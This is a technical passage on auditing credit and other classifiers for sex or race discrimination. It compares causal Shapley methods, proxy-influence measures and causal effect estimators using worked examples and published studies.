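*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which X affects M and the output equals M. Setting either variable to 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and each gets a causal Shapley value of 0.25. X affects the output only through M, and M passes on X's effect, so it's hard to say what either 0.25 measures on its own.

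In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) object that causal Shapley values make a feature look less important just because the graph also includes the features it affects. The drop from 0.06 to 0.04 when a column for shift offers was added to the file is an example.

The features share credit because their values must add up to the difference between the person's score and the average. For the person with S = 1 and H = 1, setting sex alone raises A's expected score by 0.12 and setting hours alone raises it by 0.30. These effects sum to 0.42, but the person's score is only 0.30 above average, so at least one feature must get less than its full effect. Heskes and colleagues defend sharing the credit with a theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios. They also cite work suggesting that people mostly blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, which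 would favor asymmetric values.

Shapley Flow avoids the problem by giving credit to arrows instead of features. It compares a row with a background row, starting from the background values. It follows the paths from the original causes to the score one at a time, in a random order. It passes the new values along each path and credits the resulting change in the score to every arrow on that path. It then averages these credits over many orders.

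Take one of the people who work long hours only if S = 1, whose score under C rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when S changes from 0 to 1. Shapley Flow credits the arrows as follows:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Sex → score | −0.2 |
| Sex → hours | +0.5 |
| Hours → score | +0.5 |

The 0.5 appears twice because it flows through two arrows in a row. If the auditor cuts the graph anywhere between sex and the score, the values on the arrows crossing the cut add up to 0.3. The graph shows the full penalty for sex and the full gain through hours separately, whereas C's causal Shapley value combines them into −0.05.

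Shapley Flow's credits for the two arrows out of sex equal the direct and indirect effects, −0.20 and +0.20, when averaged over everyone in the effect graph, with each person compared to themselves under the other sex. When those effects interact, Shapley Flow averages each arrow's credit over the possible orders. With C's approval threshold at 0.8, the direct effect was −30 or −70 points, depending on the hours people worked. Shapley Flow gives −50 for the direct arrow and +20 for the arrow into hours, which sum to the correct total of −30.

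Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a survival model trained on health data for 9,932 people. They compared a 40-year-old with a background person aged 35. Marginal SHAP gave age a value of 0.10, and asymmetric values, which include age's effect through blood pressure, gave it 0.16. Conditional SHAP gave it −0.26, as if being older protected against death. The 40-year-old's low serum magnesium was more typical of older people, so adding the real age lowered the predicted risk.

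Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, including the arrows among mediators, and a model of how each feature responds to its causes. Wang and colleagues say they drew the graph for the health data from a limited understanding, and they call it an oversimplification. Whether the method can work with a partial graph was an open question when they published it.

### Scoring the paths of one attribute

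PWSHAP, short for path-wise Shapley effects, is closer to what an auditor of a single attribute wants. Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023), in *PWSHAP*, start from conditional SHAP and show that each of its terms for a yes-or-no attribute is a product of two factors:

[s − P(S = 1 | known features)] × Ψ

Here s is the person's own value of the attribute, and Ψ is the difference in expected score between S = 1 and S = 0 among people with the same known features. For the person with S = 1 and H = 1 in A, Ψ is 0.24 when nothing is known and 0 when hours are known. The weights are 0.5 and 0.3, and the average of 0.5 × 0.24 and 0.3 × 0 is the same 0.06 as before. PWSHAP divides out the weights and keeps Ψ, so the result no longer shrinks when most people in the file share the person's sex.

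PWSHAP scores the path through a feature by taking Ψ with all features besides sex known and subtracting Ψ with that feature unknown and the rest known. For hours in A, the score is 0 − 0.24 = −0.24. Its sign is opposite to that of the indirect effect because the score measures how the effect of sex changes when the auditor fixes hours, which blocks the path.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues' own example of university admissions has the same feature. An applicant's sex T affects the choice of department D: 80% of applicants with T = 0 and 20% of those with T = 1 choose the department coded D = 1. Exam results Q are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and don't depend on sex. The model's output is

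Y = a_Q·Q + a_D·D + a_T·T + a_DT·D·T + a_QT·Q·T

The path-wise values are

- through the department: 0.6a_D + a_DT(d − 0.2)
- through the exam: a_QT(q − 0.5)

where d and q are the applicant's own values. Suppose choosing D = 1 adds 1 to the output and there are no interactions, so a_D = 1 and a_DT = a_QT = 0. Changing T from 0 to 1 lowers the share choosing that department by 0.6 and therefore lowers the average output by 0.6 through the department. PWSHAP reports +0.6. An auditor who read that as the effect along the path would name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

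The exam value is also easy to misread. If a_QT = 1, an applicant with q = 0.9 gets 0.4 for the path through the exam, although sex has no effect on exam results. The 0.4 comes from an interaction, in which the effect of sex on the model's output depends on the exam result. Such values average to zero over all applicants, so the average is better evidence of a path than any one person's value.

In simulations of this example, the average values separated real mediators from other features. When only the department was a mediator, the path through it scored 0.715 standard deviations of the outcome, and the path through the exam scored 0.059. The indirect part of the causal Shapley value for sex was 0.091, compared with 0.033 when there were no mediators, but the responsible feature could not be identified from it. These figures are absolute values, so they do not show the reversed sign.

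An analysis of the Adult census data is harder to interpret. For a divorced white manager aged 38, the model predicted a 53% chance of high income, about 30 percentage points above average. The path from race through marital status scored 0.361 and the path through capital gains 0.077, yet the overall difference in predicted income between white and non-white people was −0.005. Both parts of the causal Shapley value for race were below 0.005. These results don't contradict each other, because PWSHAP values don't have to add up to anything. But the score of 0.361 is the difference between the effect of race with marital status fixed and its effect with marital status left open, so at least one of those effects must be at least 0.18 in size, whether positive or negative. An auditor should report both effects as well as the difference.

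Ter-Minassian and colleagues count it as an advantage that the numbers don't depend on the direction of the arrows. Hours in A get −0.24 in both graphs, which the auditor calls mediation in the effect graph and confounding in the recruitment graph. Experts who disagree about causes can therefore work from the same numbers. But when hours are partly a mediator and partly a sign of who was recruited, an auditor can't use the numbers to determine how much of a gap is an effect of sex.

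PWSHAP has one clear advantage over marginal SHAP when a lender tries to hide discrimination from an auditor. Marginal SHAP evaluates a classifier on both realistic and impossible rows, so the lender could build one that discriminates on the realistic rows and behaves fairly on the impossible ones. In a simulation of this strategy, marginal SHAP gave values between those for a fair model and those for an openly unfair one. Conditional SHAP and PWSHAP's overall effect were nearly the same for the disguised classifier as for the openly unfair model.

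Conditional filling again requires estimating how features depend on one another, which is difficult, and dividing by the weights amplifies estimation errors. If a column such as household role almost determines a person's sex, the weight is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a small error into a very large one.

### Learning the graph and reweighting

The methods so far take the graph from the auditor. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, learn it from the data instead, in four steps:

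1. The PC algorithm proposes a graph of the features and the outcome.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow. Multiplying the strengths along each path and adding up the paths gives W, the total effect of each feature on the outcome.
3. The software computes causal Shapley values from the graph and multiplies each by |W| divided by the sum of |W| over all features.
4. It rescales the results so that they again add up to the difference between the person's score and the average.

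PC could not determine whether sex affects hours in the running example, but suppose someone supplied the effect graph and repayment followed A's formula. The total effects on repayment would then be 0.24 for sex and 0.6 for hours, giving weights of 0.29 and 0.71. After weighting and rescaling, the causal Shapley values of 0.06 and 0.24 become about 0.03 and 0.27. Sex loses about half of its value because the method counts its weaker effect twice, in both the Shapley value and the weight.

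The 0.03 does not clearly estimate any quantity. The causal Shapley value at least averages differences between interventions on the classifier's inputs, whereas W describes the real outcome. If repayment follows C's formula, the direct and indirect effects of sex on repayment cancel, so W is 0 and the results do not show C's penalty of 0.2 for sex.

The problem is more serious when the lender's classifier doesn't match what actually affects repayment. Suppose sex has no effect on repayment but the lender uses C anyway. No path leads from sex to the outcome, and Ng and colleagues prove that Causal SHAP always gives such a feature zero, which they present as a strength. In their simulated lung cancer data, smoking and stress cause both cancer risk and coffee drinking. Causal SHAP gives coffee 0, while Kernel SHAP gives it 1.95. Zero is the right answer for a doctor who wants to know what causes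 cancer. But an auditor wants to know whether the model uses a feature, and a zero for sex would mislead them if the model used it.

The final rescaling can reverse signs. Suppose two features have causal Shapley values of −0.20 and +0.25, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted values are −0.12 and +0.10, which add up to −0.02 instead of the required +0.05. Rescaling multiplies both by −2.5, giving +0.30 and −0.25, so the first feature appears to have raised the person's score when it actually lowered it.

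Causal SHAP may be useful for finding likely causes of an outcome, if its assumption of no hidden variables holds. But it is unsuitable as evidence that a classifier is unaffected by a sensitive attribute.

### Whether to use a Shapley value for one attribute

An auditor who only wants to know the effect of sex has little reason to divide the score among all the features. The total effect of 0.24 is easy to understand because it is a difference between two average scores. The causal Shapley value of 0.06 depends on the share of each sex in the file and on which mediators have their own columns, and it can be zero when the total effect is not.

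A causal Shapley value also takes longer to compute than a total effect. Simulating a total effect requires two altered copies of the file, while a causal Shapley value requires simulated rows for many different sets of known features. Heskes and colleagues say this can take considerably more computation than marginal SHAP, though no more than conditional SHAP. Ng and colleagues needed about six minutes for a medical dataset with 31 features and 368 people, and spent nearly all of that time computing the Shapley values rather than learning the graph.

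Even ranking the features does not require Shapley values. The auditor can compute each feature's total effect separately, such as 0.24 for sex and 0.6 for hours in A. These effects do not add up to anyone's score, but they don't have to for a ranking. When features are measured in different units, such as years and dollars, the auditor has to choose how large a change in each to compare. The Shapley calculation sets the size of the change automatically by comparing each person with the file.

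Shapley values are easier to justify when someone wants a whole score explained. If a lender already gives applicants a SHAP breakdown, a causal version on the same scale shows how much attribution moves from hours to sex once the graph allows for it. The causal version also covers interactions without making the auditor choose which feature to change first. Asymmetric causal values are the easiest to defend for sex because they keep its full effect relative to the average. The breakdown should show the direct part separately, because otherwise C's would show zero for sex.

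No version shows what a particular applicant's score would have been if her sex had been different. For example, A gives a woman with S = 0 and short hours a score of 0.2. In the effect graph, her causal Shapley values are −0.06 for sex and −0.24 for hours. Under the mechanism described earlier, four in seven women like her would have worked long hours if S had been 1, and A would have scored them at 0.8. The other three would still have scored 0.2, but all seven have the same causal Shapley value for sex, −0.06.

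## Auditing without a causal graph, or when sex is not an input

Many developers delete the sex column before training. SHAP then gives no attribution for sex, and an auditor can't change a person's sex in the input. In other audits, sex is an input, but no one is willing to defend a causal graph. In both situations, the auditor can still measure how the classifier's scores relate to sex if a record outside the model contains each person's sex.

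### How proxies gain weight

Deleting a column can change how much a classifier relies on the remaining columns. Suppose a lender trains a model to copy its loan officers, who approved applicants at the rates in B's formula, 0.2 + 0.1S + 0.5H. The developer deletes sex and trains on hours alone. Among people who work long hours, 70% have S = 1, so the officers approved 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 77% of them. Among the others, 30% have S = 1, so the officers approved 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 23%. The new model is therefore 0.23 + 0.54H. The weight on hours rose from 0.50 to 0.54 because hours are now a partial proxy for sex.

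*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) calls this induced discrimination and defines it as a change in the influence of features associated with the protected attribute. In the paper's example, some clerks set interest rates by subtracting terms for salary and race from a base rate. They ignore zip code, which has a correlation of r with race. A model trained to predict their rates without race as an input subtracts r times the zip code variable, so it introduces discrimination by neighborhood.

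They measure influence with marginal SHAP and with the marginal direct effect, which changes one input and lets the others keep their overall distribution. For hours, it is

MDE = E[f(S, 1)] − E[f(S, 0)]

This is 0.50 in B and 0.54 in the new model. The marginal SHAP value of hours for a person with long hours rises from 0.25 to 0.27. For sex, the marginal direct effect is the average input influence from the earlier sections. Grabowicz and colleagues prefer the marginal direct effect to the natural direct effect because the marginal effect is the same in every causal graph.

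An auditor cannot detect the change from the deployed model alone, since officers who ignored sex could also have produced 0.23 + 0.54H. The auditor needs a second model trained with sex as an input. Using that model in place of the deployed one also provides a remedy, if its score for every applicant is averaged over both values of sex, weighted by their shares in the file.

| Officers' formula | Gap | Trained without sex | Gap | Sex averaged out | Gap |
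|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.2 + 0.1S + 0.5H | 0.30 | 0.23 + 0.54H | 0.216 | 0.25 + 0.5H | 0.20 |
| C = 0.4 − 0.2S + 0.5H | 0 | 0.34 + 0.42H | 0.168 | 0.30 + 0.5H | 0.20 |

In B, averaging out sex leaves a slightly smaller gap than deleting it. In C, both methods create a gap where there was none, because they remove the penalty that offset the longer hours of people with S = 1.

Grabowicz and colleagues found the same pattern as in B when they simulated an outcome that depended on two features and the protected attribute. In a logistic regression trained without the attribute, the first feature's influence grew as they raised its correlation with the attribute. When they averaged the attribute out instead, the feature's influence stayed level and the gap between groups was smaller.

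In a second simulation, neither the protected attribute nor the first feature affected the outcome, while the second feature did and was correlated with the attribute. Several algorithms designed to equalize outcomes or error rates relied more on the first feature as its correlation with the attribute rose, because they could use it to offset the second. On COMPAS, German Credit and Adult, most of the competing methods produced smaller group gaps than averaging out. But they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of a feature correlated with it, and their accuracy was significantly lower.

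The definition takes the other features' influence in the full model as the standard. If loan officers gave too much weight to hours, averaging out sex preserves that weight. Grabowicz and colleagues acknowledge this and say that if discrimination has affected a feature such as salary, a lender should correct it first.

### Splitting the group gap by feature

An auditor without the training code can try a simpler method from SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*. The auditor computes marginal SHAP values for every person, averages each feature's values separately for each sex, and subtracts one average from the other. In A, the value for hours is 0.30 for people with long hours and −0.30 for everyone else. It averages 0.12 for people with S = 1 and −0.12 for those with S = 0, a difference of 0.24.

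| | Difference for sex | Difference for hours | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The differences always add up to the group gap because each person's SHAP values add up to their score minus the average. Here they also equal the direct and indirect effects in the effect graph. That holds for any additive model without confounding, as a short proof shows:

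1. Write the score as a constant plus a separate term for each input, g_S(S) for sex and gⱼ(Mⱼ) for each mediator. The marginal SHAP value of an input is its own term minus that term's average over the file.
2. The file averages cancel in the subtraction. The difference for sex is g_S(1) − g_S(0), and the difference for mediator j is E[gⱼ(Mⱼ) | S = 1] − E[gⱼ(Mⱼ) | S = 0].
3. The natural direct effect changes only the sex entry, which changes everyone's score by g_S(1) − g_S(0). This is the difference for sex.
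4. The natural indirect effect is the sum over mediators of E[gⱼ(Mⱼ(1))] − E[gⱼ(Mⱼ(0))]. Without confounding, the average of gⱼ(Mⱼ(s)) over everyone equals its average among the people who actually have S = s. The indirect effect is therefore the sum of the mediators' differences.

Step 4 fails when there is confounding. In the recruitment graph, the difference for hours in A is still 0.24, but none of it is an effect of sex.

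Steps 1 and 3 fail when the model's inputs interact. With C's approval threshold at 0.8, the SHAP differences are −50 percentage points for sex and +20 for hours, the same as Shapley Flow's credits, but the natural direct and indirect effects are −30 and +40. The choice of units also matters, because a model that is additive in log-odds is generally not additive in probability.

The attribution also depends on the version of SHAP. With conditional SHAP, an auditor who listed sex as an input of A would assign 0.12 of the gap to sex and 0.12 to hours.

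Decisions can differ between groups even when the difference for every feature is zero. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State et al., 2023) gives an example with two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and a score equal to the first minus the second. One group consists of the people whose flips match. Each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, and the average score is 0 in both. But everyone whose flips match scores 0, while half of the others score 1 and half score −1. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves half of the people whose flips differ and nobody whose flips match. An auditor should therefore split the gap in decisions as well as the gap in scores.

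SHAP's guide tests the method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, using a boosted-tree model of default risk. In the simulation, true default does not depend on sex. When women's reported incomes were understated by up to $30,000, their predicted risk rose, and the difference in SHAP values between women and men correctly appeared in reported income. The guide acknowledges that the result would have looked the same if women had really earned less.

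A further experiment put the error in the training labels, recording 30% of women as defaulters instead of 40%. At first no gap appeared, because none of the features was correlated with sex. After the simulation added a shopping score that was correlated with sex, the model used it to reproduce the error. The simulation also understated women's job histories, which offset the first error and left almost no overall gap, but the SHAP differences still showed both errors. When sex was added as an input, the whole difference for the shopping score moved to sex, while the difference for job history did not move.

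The guide suggests using this retraining, the same comparison that detects induced discrimination, to separate errors in labels from errors in features. In the example with loan officers, adding sex back as an input lowers the difference for hours from 0.216 to 0.20. But the guide's interpretation works only because true default rates were equal by construction. In real data, the sex column could also pick up a true difference in repayment that the other features miss.

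### Obscuring sex in the other columns

Another approach removes the information about sex from the data and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, do this without retraining the classifier:

1. Choose the attribute to remove, here sex.
2. Change every other column so that its distribution is the same for both sexes, moving values as little as possible. A woman who works longer hours than 80% of women and a man who works longer hours than 80% of men both get the number midway between their original hours.
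3. Run the unchanged classifier on the new rows.
4. Measure the drop in accuracy, or count how many predictions change.

In the running example, 70% of one group and 30% of the other work long hours, so the auditor changes hours for 20% of each group to make both shares 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, this changes A's decisions for 20% of people, although shuffling the sex column would change none.

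Adler and colleagues audited a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset. Sex appeared to have no influence on the tree's predictions under an earlier method, which randomizes one column and leaves the others unchanged. Obscuring sex with their own procedure changed 13% of the predictions. The procedure also handled duplicate columns well, giving the same score to Adult's categorical and numeric versions of education.

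Some of the other scores are harder to believe. Obscuring the census sampling weight changed 17% of predictions, which made this technical column look more influential than sex. This is probably because the procedure divides numerical features into many bins. Small bins differ by chance, and removing those differences requires altering a lot of data.

Adler and colleagues also warn that changing one column at a time may not remove all information about an attribute, because columns can reveal it in combination. In the extreme case of the two coin flips, neither flip alone is related to the group, so the procedure would change nothing, although the two together identify everyone's group.

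*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips et al., 2019) uses neural networks that can account for such combinations. An encoder compresses each row, without the attribute, into a short code. A second network predicts the attribute from the code, and training penalizes the encoder when the prediction is accurate. A third network, the decoder, rebuilds the row from the code and the attribute. The auditor then treats the decoder and the classifier as one model and computes the attribute's SHAP value in it. In this model, changing the attribute also changes the features that carry information about it.

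In the running example, the random number U from the earlier mechanism would be a perfect code, because it is unrelated to sex and, together with sex, determines hours. With this code, the average SHAP value of sex in A is 0.12 for people with S = 1 and −0.12 for people with S = 0, so SHAP attributes the whole gap of 0.24 to sex. But an actual encoder could not recover U from a yes-or-no column, so its results would contain some error.

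Marx and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 rows with two independent features, x and y, and copies such as 2x and x². The model's output was x + y. Ordinary SHAP assigned the copies no influence. With a perfect code built by hand, the method assigned the same influence to every version of x and y, and none to an unrelated noise column. With a trained encoder, the pattern was similar but noisier. On the Adult dataset, the method assigned substantially more influence to sex than ordinary SHAP did.

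Auditors who use this method should report its errors along with its scores. One error compares the rebuilt rows with the originals. Another is the squared error in guessing the attribute, divided by the attribute's variance. If the result is below 1, the code may still contain information about the attribute. On Adult, this error was worse for some rare categories. The scores do not add up to a prediction, because the auditor trains a new set of networks for each feature.

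Both methods measure how much of the classifier's output depends on information about sex, whichever columns carry it. Marx and colleagues also aim to identify proxies and show which affects the classifier most. But their procedure gives each feature its own overall score and does not divide the score for sex among the columns that carry the information.

### Tracing the information to particular inputs

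*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) identifies those columns by separating two kinds of importance. Direct importance is how much accuracy improves when the auditor replaces random values of an input with the real ones, as in permutation importance. Associative importance is how much accuracy improves when the auditor knows only one variable, such as sex, and fills in all of the classifier's inputs from people who share the same value of that variable.

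Suppose A is calibrated and the auditor uses squared error.

| How the auditor fills in hours | A's squared error |
|---|---|
| At random from the whole file | 0.340 |
| At random from people of the same sex | 0.311 |
| With the person's real hours | 0.160 |

The direct importance of hours is 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18, and the associative importance of sex is 0.34 − 0.311 = 0.029. Sex therefore accounts for 16% of the importance of hours, which is the square of the 0.4 correlation between sex and hours.

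With more columns, the auditor can split either figure. To measure how much information about sex enters through hours, the auditor fills in hours from people of the same sex and fills in every other input without using sex. To find where the importance of hours comes from, the auditor fills in hours using sex alone, then age alone, and so on. These parts can overlap, so König and colleagues also offer a slower version that uses Shapley's formula to make them add up to the total.

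They tested this version on simulated census data in which sex affected income directly and also through household role and type of employer. It correctly identified the columns through which information about sex reached the predictions. In a medical simulation, the training labels wrongly depended on a blood test that was not an input to the model. The model used patients' cycling habits as a proxy for the test, and the faster version attributed all of cycling's importance to the test. Both simulations used linear relationships and normally distributed noise, which make the conditional distributions easy to estimate. Filling in some inputs separately from others can also create impossible rows.

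Both kinds of importance measure accuracy, so like permutation importance they can miss a proxy that lowers women's scores without improving predictions.

### Predicting sex from SHAP values

Mougan and colleagues audit a classifier by testing whether the protected attribute can be predicted from its SHAP values. They compute these values for people outside the training data, leaving out the value for the protected attribute if it is an input. They then train a second classifier, the inspector, on half of these people and test it on the other half.

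The measure is the inspector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person with S = 1 above a random person with S = 0, counting ties as half. If the SHAP values are independent of sex, the AUC is 0.5. The scores are then also independent of sex, because each score is the sum of its SHAP values and a constant. The scores can be independent of sex even when the SHAP values are not, because dependencies in the SHAP values can cancel in the sum.

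In simulations with 10,000 rows, where one feature was correlated with the attribute but irrelevant to the outcome, the inspector did not raise a false alarm, but an inspector trained on the raw features did. For a linear model of income trained on US census survey data, the AUC for distinguishing people recorded as White from those recorded as "Other" was 0.736. With boosted trees, education contributed strongly to the differences between racial groups, and working hours less.

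In the running example, the inspector's only input is the SHAP value of hours. The AUC for A is 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70. It would still be 0.70 if A added 0.001 for long hours instead of 0.6, because the two SHAP values would still be distinct. The test detects whether the classifier uses information related to sex, but the auditor needs the group differences to find out how much this matters.

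Mougan and colleagues call the condition they test "equal treatment", which could mislead a lawyer. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, equates it with the absence of disparate treatment, so an inspector that beats chance would prove that the model treats the groups differently. Model A is a counterexample, because the inspector reaches an AUC of 0.70 even though A gives the same score to any two people with the same hours and passes the but-for test in *Bostock*. That AUC is better evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim.

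### Why these methods cannot replace a causal graph

Every method so far uses only the classifier and the joint distribution of sex, the features and, in some cases, the outcomes. The effect graph and the recruitment graph have the same joint distribution, so each method must give the same result for both.

| Result for A | Effect graph | Recruitment graph |
|---|---|---|
| Group difference in SHAP, hours | 0.24 | 0.24 |
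| Decisions changed by obscuring sex (threshold 0.5) | 20% | 20% |
| Group difference in SHAP, sex, after disentangling | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Associative importance of sex | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| AUC for predicting sex | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total effect of sex | 0.24 | 0 |

Terms such as "indirect influence" can hide this. Adler et al. and Marx et al. use that term for influence through proxies. Hours are a proxy for sex in both graphs but a mediator only in the effect graph.

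If the lender had recorded the recruitment channel, comparing people within the same channel would help. In the recruitment graph, the difference for hours would disappear within each channel. In the earlier example where sex and recruitment both affect hours, the difference would be 0.12, the total effect. But the auditor would have to assume that the channel is a confounder. If sex affected which channel people came through, the comparison would remove part of the effect.

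In a disparate impact case, the group difference of 0.24 is useful whichever graph is right, because it identifies the use of hours as the practice the lender has to justify.

### Fairness importance scores from 2026

Two papers from 2026 score features by their contribution to a group gap. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, extend the group differences in SHAP to other measures, such as approval rates and true positive rates, and add a significance test for each feature. They also report each feature's contribution to each group's result before taking the difference between groups, which helps a lender choose a remedy. If income raises both sexes' acceptance rates, but men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both rates. Reducing the role of marital status also raises women's acceptance rate if that feature helps men and hurts women.

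An audit of the Adult data used five attribution rules, including Shapley's, and decided by majority whether a feature was unfair. Most of the rules indicated that age and weekly hours penalized women, while marital status penalized men. The test's results were consistent with bootstrapping and took less time to compute. A significant difference still shows only an association with sex.

In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) score a feature by shuffling or deleting its column, retraining the model and measuring the change in bias. A negative score means the feature makes the model less fair. Suppose people repay at the rates in A's formula and the model's only input is hours. Without hours, the model gives everyone the same output, so the gap falls from 0.24 to 0 and hours get a score of −0.24. If the file also has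 the duplicate hours column from payroll records, the retrained model uses that column instead, the gap stays at 0.24, and hours get a score of 0.

Little and colleagues recognize that correlated features weaken the shuffling score. Their faster version of the deletion score trains 2,000 small random forests, each on a random fifth of the rows and columns, and compares the forests that lack a feature with the average of all the forests. A forest that lacks one of two duplicate features will usually lack the other, so both can get credit. On Adult, being a husband had the most negative fairness score, and weekly hours reduced fairness but were important for accuracy. On German Credit, loan duration and credit amount were both fair and predictive.

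These scores describe a collection of small models, not the lender's classifier. They can also make direct use of sex look beneficial. If repayment follows C's formula and the model uses both columns, the group gap is 0. Retraining without sex produces a gap of 0.168, so sex gets a score of +0.168 for improving fairness, even though C subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone with S = 1.

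## Tests of causal methods against SHAP and permutation importance

Researchers who propose a causal method usually compare it with SHAP or permutation importance, and the causal method usually scores better. Scoring the methods requires a correct answer to compare their outputs with, and the result depends heavily on where that answer comes from.

### LEWIS on synthetic credit data

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, introduced LEWIS, a system that explains yes-or-no decisions with a causal graph. It compares a favorable value of an attribute with a less favorable one and computes two probabilities:

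- The **necessity score** covers people who have the favorable value and were approved. It is the share of them whom the model would have refused if they had had the other value.
- The **sufficiency score** covers people who have the less favorable value and were refused. It is the share of them whom the model would have approved if they had had the favorable value.

LEWIS gives one approved applicant's credit history a necessity score of 53%, meaning that with a worse history he would have had a 53% chance of being refused the loan.

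The scores can differ a lot from each other and from one causal graph to another. For the effect graph, the table uses the earlier mechanism, in which four in ten people work long hours only if S = 1.

| | Effect graph | Recruitment graph |
|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 0.5: necessity of S = 1 | 57% | 0 |
| A, threshold 0.5: sufficiency of S = 1 | 57% | 0 |
| C, threshold 0.8: necessity of S = 0 | 100% | 100% |
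| C, threshold 0.8: sufficiency of S = 0 | 30% | 70% |

With a threshold of 0.8, C approves only people with S = 0 and long hours. All of them would lose the loan if their sex were different, so the necessity score is 100%. The sufficiency score is lower because C would still refuse many people with S = 1 for short hours.

These scores depend on assumptions beyond the data and the graph. Without the assumed mechanism, the necessity score for A in the effect graph could be anywhere from 57% to 100%. LEWIS gets a single figure by assuming monotonicity, meaning that moving to the more favorable value never turns an approval into a refusal.

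To test LEWIS, Galhotra and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applicants using the causal structure of the German Credit data and trained a random forest to predict their credit scores. Age and sex affected the output only through other features, such as savings and the status of the applicant's checking account. LEWIS's estimates were close to the true necessity and sufficiency scores, which the researchers calculated from the simulation's equations. When they made the effect of age violate monotonicity, the estimates stayed within 5% of the true scores unless the violation was large. SHAP and permutation importance gave scores close to 0 for both age and sex.

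This is good evidence that LEWIS can estimate its own scores when the graph is right, but it doesn't show that the other two methods failed. Neither age nor sex directly affected the output, so their correct input influence is near 0, as it is for sex in classifier A. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP values are not directly comparable with LEWIS's probabilities, so they compare rankings instead. But rankings by total and direct influence should differ too.

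### CAFÉ on five datasets

Mazhar and Galhotra tested their tool, CAFÉ, more broadly. CAFÉ estimates total, direct and indirect effects by comparing the model's average predictions for people who differ in a feature but have the same confounder values. This is faster than the row-by-row simulation described earlier, which they call causal fuzzing.

Two of the datasets used to test CAFÉ are semi-synthetic, with 10,000 rows each and known equations. In the heart disease data, smoking raises blood pressure and body mass index, which in turn affect the risk of disease. Smoking has the largest true influence, and CAFÉ ranked it first, while SHAP and permutation importance ranked it second to last. When the researchers trained a model without the smoking column, CAFÉ still ranked smoking first and the other methods ranked it last. In the second dataset, on performance scores, CAFÉ attributed almost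 no direct influence to gender but a substantial indirect influence through education and experience.

The other three datasets are German Credit, Adult and a survey of drug use. On Adult, CAFÉ ranked education, sex and age near the top for both a random forest and a neural network. SHAP and permutation importance gave more weight to marital status, which the models use directly.

The paper contradicts itself in two places, more seriously in its description of the performance data. One passage says that experience affects performance only indirectly, through education and income, while another says that experience has a strong direct effect and that education affects experience. The arrow between education and experience therefore points in opposite directions, although the dataset is meant to provide a known causal graph. Mazhar and Galhotra fault SHAP and permutation importance for ranking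 experience first when its true rank is third of four. Ranking it first is correct by input influence if experience has the strongest direct effect, but is a real error if experience has no direct effect, and the two descriptions do not settle which is the case.

The other contradiction is about age in the Adult data. One passage lists age among CAFÉ's top three features and another ranks it fifth, though both cite the same chart. The second passage contrasts this rank with age's first place among people under 40, to show that a ranking for everyone can hide what matters in a subgroup. The contrast is weaker if age was already in the top three overall.

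CAFÉ is certainly fast. These are average run times on Adult, in seconds:

| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | under 0.001 | 416 | 565 |
| Permutation importance | 0.11 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| Causal fuzzing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| CAFÉ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

SHAP computes a separate set of values for each person, while CAFÉ computes averages over a group. An auditor who needs only one average for sex could also get it quickly by overwriting the sex column and rerunning the model.

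Mazhar and Galhotra also put errors into the causal graphs. Adding 50% more arrows or removing 25% of them changed at most 5% of the rankings. Removing half of the arrows changed up to 17%, and connecting every pair of variables changed 19% on German Credit. They conclude that CAFÉ tolerates moderate errors in the graph. Stable rankings are not very reassuring for an audit of one attribute, though. Deleting the arrow from sex to hours in the effect graph reduces the total effect of sex on A's score from 0.24 to 0. Hours still rank first and sex second, but the audit would now find that sex has no total effect on the score.

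### Mortgage denials in New York

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, compared a causal analysis with SHAP using data on 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The mediators are income, credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The confounders include the neighborhood's median income and minority share. Rajamanickam estimated the effects on a sample of 30,000 applications.

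| | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of race | 7.9 | |
| Direct effect | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| SHAP attribution to race | 0.8 | |

The 7.9 points are an estimated effect, slightly larger than the raw gap, although Rajamanickam calls them the observed disparity in the abstract. Rajamanickam concludes that about 77% of the disparity occurs through applicants' finances and cannot be detected by SHAP, and that the remaining 1.9 points are a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

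These are interventional effects, a variant of the natural effects defined earlier. The natural direct effect gives each applicant the finances they would have had if white. The interventional version gives each applicant finances drawn at random from white applicants in similar neighborhoods, then changes the applicant's race.

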